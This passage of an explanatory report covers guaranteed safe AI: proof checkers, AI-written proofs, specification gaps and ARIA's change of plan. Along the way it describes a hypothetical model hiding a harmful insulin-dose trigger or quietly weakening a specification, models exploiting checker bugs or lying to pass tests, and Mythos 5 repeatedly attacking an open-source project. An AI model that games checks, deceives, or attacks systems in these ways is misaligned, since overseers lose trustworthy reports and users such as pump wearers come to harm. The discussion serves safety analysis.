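Dickson's last objection was that outsiders would find it hard to check that a proof applies to a particular machine. Anyone with a proof checker can confirm that a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid, but the synthesiser in front of them might differ from the one in the proof because of a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine running it. Dickson concluded that such proofs would require intensive and continuous physical inspections.

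Ammann replied that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system if the hardware is protected against tampering. For the pump, a digital signature could show the wearer's doctor that the installed software is the version the manufacturer verified, but not that the motor delivers the right amount. Cryptography therefore reduces the need for inspections but does not remove it, so rival governments would still need some inspections before relying on each other's certificates.

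The fifth premise is true of properties that depend little on the outside world, such as the limiter's cap. For effects on people, a proof can replace tests of the AI system with tests of the world model. This is an improvement if the world model is simpler and easier to test than the AI. A model of insulin's effects probably is, but nobody has such a model of manipulation.

### Does the word "guaranteed" mislead?

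Dickson accused advocates of GS AI of promising zero failure rates for complex systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñé called this inaccurate and unfair. GS AI allows a bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that it is zero. Martinez Suñé thought the ambitious goal would be useful even if nobody fully reached it, because it gives researchers a way to measure their progress.

Critics and defenders of guaranteed safe AI were partly talking about different people. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) rejected the weak sense of "provable", which is persuading a judge, and wanted "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". *A list of core AI safety problems* says that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, and instead offers guaranteed bounds on the probability of one. Dickson's description fits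 Tegmark's talk much better than it fits the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

In reply to Martinez Suñé, Dickson argued that the applications people care about would need something close to certainty anyway. If a DNA synthesiser had a 1% chance of making a dangerous sequence each time somebody tried, a terrorist who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of success. This is a good argument against a bound of 1%, but not against a bound of one in a billion. Dickson also suspected that even a guarantee with 50% confidence would require almost as detailed a model as a guarantee close to 100%. The pump is a counterexample, because a crude range for the effect of insulin was enough for a bound of one in 10,000, although that bound doesn't include the chance that the range itself is wrong.

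Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and the engineers think there is a 5% chance that it is wrong in some way that matters. If they know nothing about what happens in that case, the most they can say is that the total probability of harm is at most

0.05 + 0.000001 = 0.050001

Nearly all of this risk comes from the model, so tightening the proof's bound to one in a billion would make almost no difference. A manufacturer that advertised "guaranteed to one in a million" would be leaving out a risk 50,000 times larger.

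Even some supporters dislike the name. In the discussion under Ammann's post, a researcher who works on GS AI described it as a source of layers in a "swiss cheese" defence, where every layer has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. The researcher added that the word "guarantee" does not suggest this at all. Another commenter did not think of GS AI as a source of such layers.

Formal verification researchers had a similar dispute over the word "verified", and the seL4 project now publishes a list of what its proofs assume. Such a list would help with GS AI but would not be enough, because most of seL4's assumptions concern a computer, and engineers know a great deal about how computers fail. The pump's list would include "one unit of insulin never lowers this wearer's glucose by more than 50 mg/dL". A buyer would also need to know how many people the manufacturer had tested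 that on, for how long, and whether any were ill at the time.

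## Verified products from unverified models

Both sides of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI would like more software to come with a proof. They disagree mostly about whether anyone can model people and the physical world, which matters much less for an ordinary program. They can agree on an arrangement that descends from Necula's proof-carrying code. An untrusted author, which can now be a language model, supplies a program and a proof, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects them, so nobody has to verify the model's weights.

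### The propose-and-check loop

Suppose the pump's manufacturer needs new code between the neural network and the motor. This controller must enforce both the limiter's hourly cap and the gatekeeper's glucose rule.

1. The engineers write a specification.
2. A language model, running on an isolated computer, writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. The checker tests every step of the proof. If a step fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
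4. When a proof passes, the engineers install exactly that program. Everything else the model wrote stays on the isolated computer.

As before, *p* is the dose the network proposes, *s* is the total of the last eleven doses and *d* is the dose sent to the motor. The controller also receives *a*, the insulin still acting in the body, and the glucose reading *G*. All the insulin figures are in tenths of a unit. Dafny and Verus, two systems for writing verified programs, mark preconditions with "requires" and postconditions with "ensures", so a first draft of the specification might look like this:

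```
requires  s <= 40
ensures   d >= 0
ensures   s + d <= 40
ensures   d = 0  or  5*(a + d) <= G - 90
```

The last line is the gatekeeper's rule in tenths of a unit, with an exception that always allows the pump to deliver nothing. For a wearer at 150 with 0.8 units active, it still allows up to 0.4 more.

The validity of the proof doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Suppose a malicious model writes a program with a hidden instruction to deliver ten units whenever *G* is exactly 113. That program breaks the hourly cap, so no valid proof exists that it meets the specification, and a sound checker will reject every proof the model submits.

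An unverified model could still look for a bug in the checker, so the checker should be small. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple warns that more capable models will probably find ways to exploit even SafeVerify, a tool that confirms that a Lean proof proves the intended theorem. Dafny and Verus have a larger trusted base than Lean because they rely on an automatic solver to find many of the proof steps.

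The specification is a different matter. The model does not even have to be dishonest to exploit a bad one. This one-line program satisfies the whole draft:

```
d := 0
```

The one-line program never delivers any insulin, so the wearer would become seriously ill. The engineers need another "ensures" line requiring *d* to be the largest whole number up to *p* that satisfies the other lines, or 0 if *p* is negative. Then only one dose is acceptable in each situation, and the one-line program fails whenever the network proposes insulin that the rules allow.

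If the model also drafts the specification, its honesty matters a great deal. A dishonest model could change 90 to 60, which would let glucose fall to 40, or it could add the precondition "requires s < 0". Because s, the total of eleven doses, is never negative, the specification would then cover no possible situation, and every program would meet it. The checker would accept the proof in both cases.

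### AI-written proofs in mathematics

The second step used to take the most work. The first proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. But in autumn 2026, AI systems found proofs for three famous problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the million-dollar Navier–Stokes problem. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. Katz and colleagues used 3-SAT to show that verifying neural networks is hard in the worst case. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, with a version for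 Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result means that the permanent, a quantity similar to a matrix's determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

People could accept these results without trusting the AI systems. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), Lance Fortnow notes that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. De Millo and colleagues had thought long formal proofs about programs would never attract this kind of attention.

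The loop is easier to apply to mathematics because somebody has usually done the first step already. Specialists have agreed on what VP ≠ VNP means since the late 1970s, for example. The statement is short, and its truth doesn't depend on a sensor or a motor.

Even so, people have to read a theorem's statement. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds with no outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* A proof checker can confirm both this theorem and OpenAI's, but it cannot determine which one people wanted. Mathematicians can, because they know the problem well. The pump's specification is harder to judge because it is new and perhaps five engineers have read it.

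### Benchmarks of verified programming

Benchmarks differ in how much the model has to write, as a comparison in *P³* (2026) shows. In DafnyBench, the model is given the program and the specification and writes only the proof. Vericoding supplies 12,504 specifications, and the model writes a program and a proof for each. In Verina and Clever, the model starts from a description of the task and writes the specification, the program and the proof.

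Vericoding (2025) reported that off-the-shelf models solved 82% of its tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Lean is harder partly because the model has to write out the proof, while Dafny's solver finds much of it automatically.

Scores are far lower when the model has to do everything. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report that on 687 programming competition problems from *VeriContest* (2026), GPT-5.5 succeeded from start to finish 5.51% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 1.88%. Their own system, in which seven agents built on Opus 4.7 divide the work and repair failed proofs, reached 7.79%. The comparison is rough because the systems had different numbers of attempts and different chances to fix mistakes. Both models were available by May 2026, and the companies' newer systems would probably do better.

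A high verification rate can mean very little, however. Vempaty and colleagues also reproduced a 2025 method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and software translates it into Python after verification. They ran it with Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the 164 short programming tasks in HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no "ensures" line. Dafny had shown that these programs would finish and not perform certain invalid operations, but it had shown nothing general about whether their answers were right.

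The 2025 method worked as its designers intended. Its instructions call for tests instead of postconditions, and Dafny assumes during verification that the tests will pass, so 99.1% is not the share of programs proved correct.

Their own system always includes a postcondition that refers to a separately written requirement. Yet 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on two sets of Rust programming tasks. Vempaty and colleagues give an example of how this can happen, using a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the only requirement is that the result must not be negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

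### Checking that a specification says what people meant

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to drop every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Both wishes have an exact specification, and a model can write a correct program for either, but only the user knows which one is right.

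Experts can miss the same kind of gap as in the pump's draft. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. An empty result always satisfies this. It should also have required the result to include every shared element.

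An automated method found this error. It starts with a few inputs for which people know the right output. The specification should accept each right output, and it should reject the output after somebody changes it. The engineers could test their draft like this, for a wearer at 150 with 0.8 units active who has had no insulin in the past hour, when the network proposes one unit:

| Dose delivered | Should the specification accept it? | First draft | With the extra line |
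|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 0.5 units | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| 0 units | No | Accepts | Rejects |

The last row shows the missing requirement before anyone has written a program. In the study Lahiri describes, the method found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two with copy-and-paste errors. But it can only catch mistakes that show up in the chosen examples. It would not reveal that a unit of insulin sometimes lowers glucose by more than 50 mg/dL, because the engineers would calculate the expected doses from the same false assumption.

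In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how common bad specifications are. They collected 13,716 files in which language models had written a specification, a program and a proof for one of 762 tasks. The files that Verus accepted then went through three more checks. The first looked for vacuous specifications, such as those with a precondition that is never true. The second used examples of right and wrong outputs. The third tried to prove that the model's specification was equivalent to a reference specification for the task.

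Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three. This probably understates their quality, because a failed attempt to prove two specifications equivalent doesn't show that they differ. The examples give firmer evidence, and 23.6% of the accepted files failed on them. One specification, for a program that picks the shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the program could have returned [9] and still met the specification.

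The reference specifications had mistakes too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective. After the team repaired one, 10 of the 11 files that had failed the comparison with it turned out to be equivalent.

A system called TiCoder asks the user what a program should do without requiring anyone to read a formula. It has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs that give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. For the pump, it might ask a diabetes specialist whether the wearer in the table should get 0.4 units or none. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%, but the study was small and used short benchmark tasks. Lahiri acknowledges that nobody yet knows what a postcondition would look like for much real software,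 such as a program that responds to events as they happen.

Specifications are easier to write where people have already agreed on what they want, as in mathematics. For network protocols, engineers publish standards that describe what a valid message looks like. A system called 3DGen uses language models to turn these standards into formal descriptions of the message formats, and a verified tool then generates the code that reads the messages. 3DGen has produced such code for 20 standard formats.

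### Models that prove individual answers

The propose-and-check loop produces a proof about a whole program. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, wanted a trained model to prove each answer it gives. People first write a verifier for one particular task. The verifier asks the model questions about its answer, perhaps over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects it. It must have two properties:

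- Completeness: for every input, there is some way to convince the verifier of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every input, no model can convince it of a wrong answer with probability greater than *s*, even a model with unlimited computing power that knows exactly how the verifier works.

Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer is right. Such an answer has a short proof. Suppose the model says that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21. Dividing shows that 21 is a common divisor, and the model can show that no larger one exists by pointing out that

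5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21

Any number that divides both 105 and 252 must also divide 5 × 105 − 2 × 252, which equals 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. The verifier can check this with a few lines of arithmetic, and the check does not depend on how the model found the 5 and the 2.

Soundness means that, for every question, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, but the model's success rate is only an average over the questions it usually receives. If the verifier accepts a proportion *β* of the model's answers to those questions, then at least a proportion *β* − *s* of all the model's answers to them are right. With *β* = 96% and *s* = 1%, at least 95% are right. On unfamiliar questions, the model may fail to prove its answers much more often, but the verifier will still reject wrong answers with probability at least 99%. A change in the inputs can therefore make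 the model less useful without making the verifier less reliable, whereas it can invalidate a guarantee based on tests.

The 1% limits the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much higher. If a model gave only wrong answers, the verifier would accept at most about one in a hundred, but every accepted answer would be wrong. Anyone relying on accepted answers still needs to know that the model is usually right, or needs a verifier with a much smaller *s*.

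In theory, such verifiers exist for many problems, including any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a reasonable amount of memory. But someone has to define the right answer exactly and write a verifier for it. The pump's network could prove that a dose follows from the equations for the wearer's metabolism, but it couldn't prove that those equations describe the wearer accurately.

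Amit and colleagues proposed two training methods, one of which rewards the model when the verifier accepts its proof. Developers have since trained large language models in much the same way, though they often check the answers with just a set of tests.

### ARIA's change of plan

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled Technical Area 2 (TA2), the part of its original plan meant to develop specialised AI systems, shortly before applications for TA2's next phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, and that general models would soon have many of the skills TA2 was supposed to develop. Dalrymple had also come to think that ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools for writing specifications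 and proofs.

ARIA also hopes that AI companies will use the tools in training. Dalrymple argued that a proof checker would be much harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because the model has to prove that its program is right in every case. This is true if the specification is good. Under the first draft of the pump's specification, training would reward a model for writing a controller that never delivers insulin.

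Nora Ammann took over as programme director in spring 2026 and set out the new plan in May, in the second version of *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple had wanted to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. Ammann thinks agreement on this is now less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's programme page, the old plan for applications assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA now considers that assumption false.

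Cybersecurity suits the method because much of what engineers need to specify is inside the computer. HACMS had already shown that verified components could help vehicles withstand skilled attackers, and AI may now reduce the work the proofs require. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In a 2026 funding call, ARIA sought teams to build and verify critical components and other teams to attack them.

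As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects people to have to place most of their trust in the specifications and their assumptions. The programme is therefore also funding ways for people to inspect them, such as AI tools that point out odd cases and hidden assumptions. The new plan still depends on alignment because the propose-and-check loop protects engineers from a false proof, but not from an assistant that notices a dangerous gap in the specification and doesn't report it. The plan assumes that AI can help a lot without being trusted blindly, but that the amount of help depends on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". It also leaves open whether people will still be able to steer the most advanced models in 2030.

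### Dalrymple's change of view

ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change of director as a normal handover. Directors usually serve three years, and Dalrymple had served almost three. He remains a technical adviser to the programme, but he started his own alignment project in April 2026, and his reasons for optimism about AI have changed completely.

He gave two main reasons in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution. One is that his original plan needed everyone with enough computing power to adopt a safe method, and he no longer thinks they will. He cites a report that China has a huge project to make its own advanced chips. He argues that even if the project fails, the chance of its success makes an agreement to slow down unattractive.

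Dalrymple still thinks the method could work technically. He would keep a very capable AI isolated and, as Ammann also proposed, accept only solutions with a proof that no other solution is correct. He estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of GDP. Shah had asked for such a figure when the two sides debated guaranteed safe AI, and nobody had offered one. Dalrymple did not explain how he arrived at his estimate, and he agrees that it is far less than AI could contribute without the restriction.

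The other reason is that he now trusts some models' values. He had long questioned new language models about philosophy to see whether they were becoming wise. Until 2025 he thought they were not, and he calls OpenAI's o3 "a pathological liar". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 impressed him, and he believes most of their successors have improved further. In 2022 he put the chance that AI ends in disaster for humanity at over 70%, and he now puts it at under 5%.

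In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, Dalrymple argued that the best models have learned what it means to be good, instead of merely imitating human values. He starts from experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training a model in one virtue should improve it in others. He thinks rewarding a model for passing tests has the opposite effect, because deception is sometimes the easiest way to pass.

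The experiments show that bad behaviour can spread from one area to another. They are weaker evidence that good behaviour also spreads, or that it lasts when a model has something to gain from behaving badly. Most of Dalrymple's confidence comes instead from long conversations with the models, and he told The Cognitive Revolution, "I can't even transfer the evidence". He added that listeners should not change their minds just because he is convinced. A sceptic can run a proof checker on a stranger's program and get the same answer as everyone else, but has no similar way to check Dalrymple's impressions.

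Alfour objected that models still regularly lie to him, and that their answers to moral questions contradict each other depending on the prompt. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive users, but replied that a model can understand what is good without reliably acting on it, just as a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam. Alfour also warned that long conversations change the user. People get used to whatever they spend time with, and a chatbot adapts to its user, so someone who talks to one for hundreds of hours may come to find its answers wise for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Dalrymple acknowledged the effect and said he had deliberately amplified it to learn more from the models.

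Dalrymple also thinks it would be dangerous to pause AI development now. He argues that openly available models are already close to dangerous abilities, so the world needs well-behaved AI quickly to build defences. Vals, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, asked whether it made sense to trust such impressions over a pause, which would reduce the risk under many different views of how AI works. Vals left the question for later. A commenter called Dalrymple's theory of what is good "only a promissory note" until he fills in the details. Vendrov, who had thought Dalrymple understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, found his recent writing "quite strange and under-discussed".

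Dalrymple still sees a use for proofs. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and wants well-behaved ones to form a coalition against them, using formal verification to prove things to each other and to rewrite critical software. He also expects the coalition to cope with occasional bad behaviour by its own members. He argues that if twenty AI systems work together and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against the others on a given day, a majority will never turn at the same time.

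This would be true if the twenty failed independently, but even programs that separate teams wrote for the same task have tended to fail together, and copies of one model are far more alike than those programs. When UK AISI replayed Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project, the model continued the attack in every run, so twenty copies in the same position would probably all have attacked. Dalrymple thinks that giving the copies different instructions is probably enough to make them differ, and that using models from several companies would be better. The replay partly supports him. When researchers stopped Mythos 5 and asked about the attack, it often said the attack was wrong, so a copy assigned to judge the plan might have voted against it.
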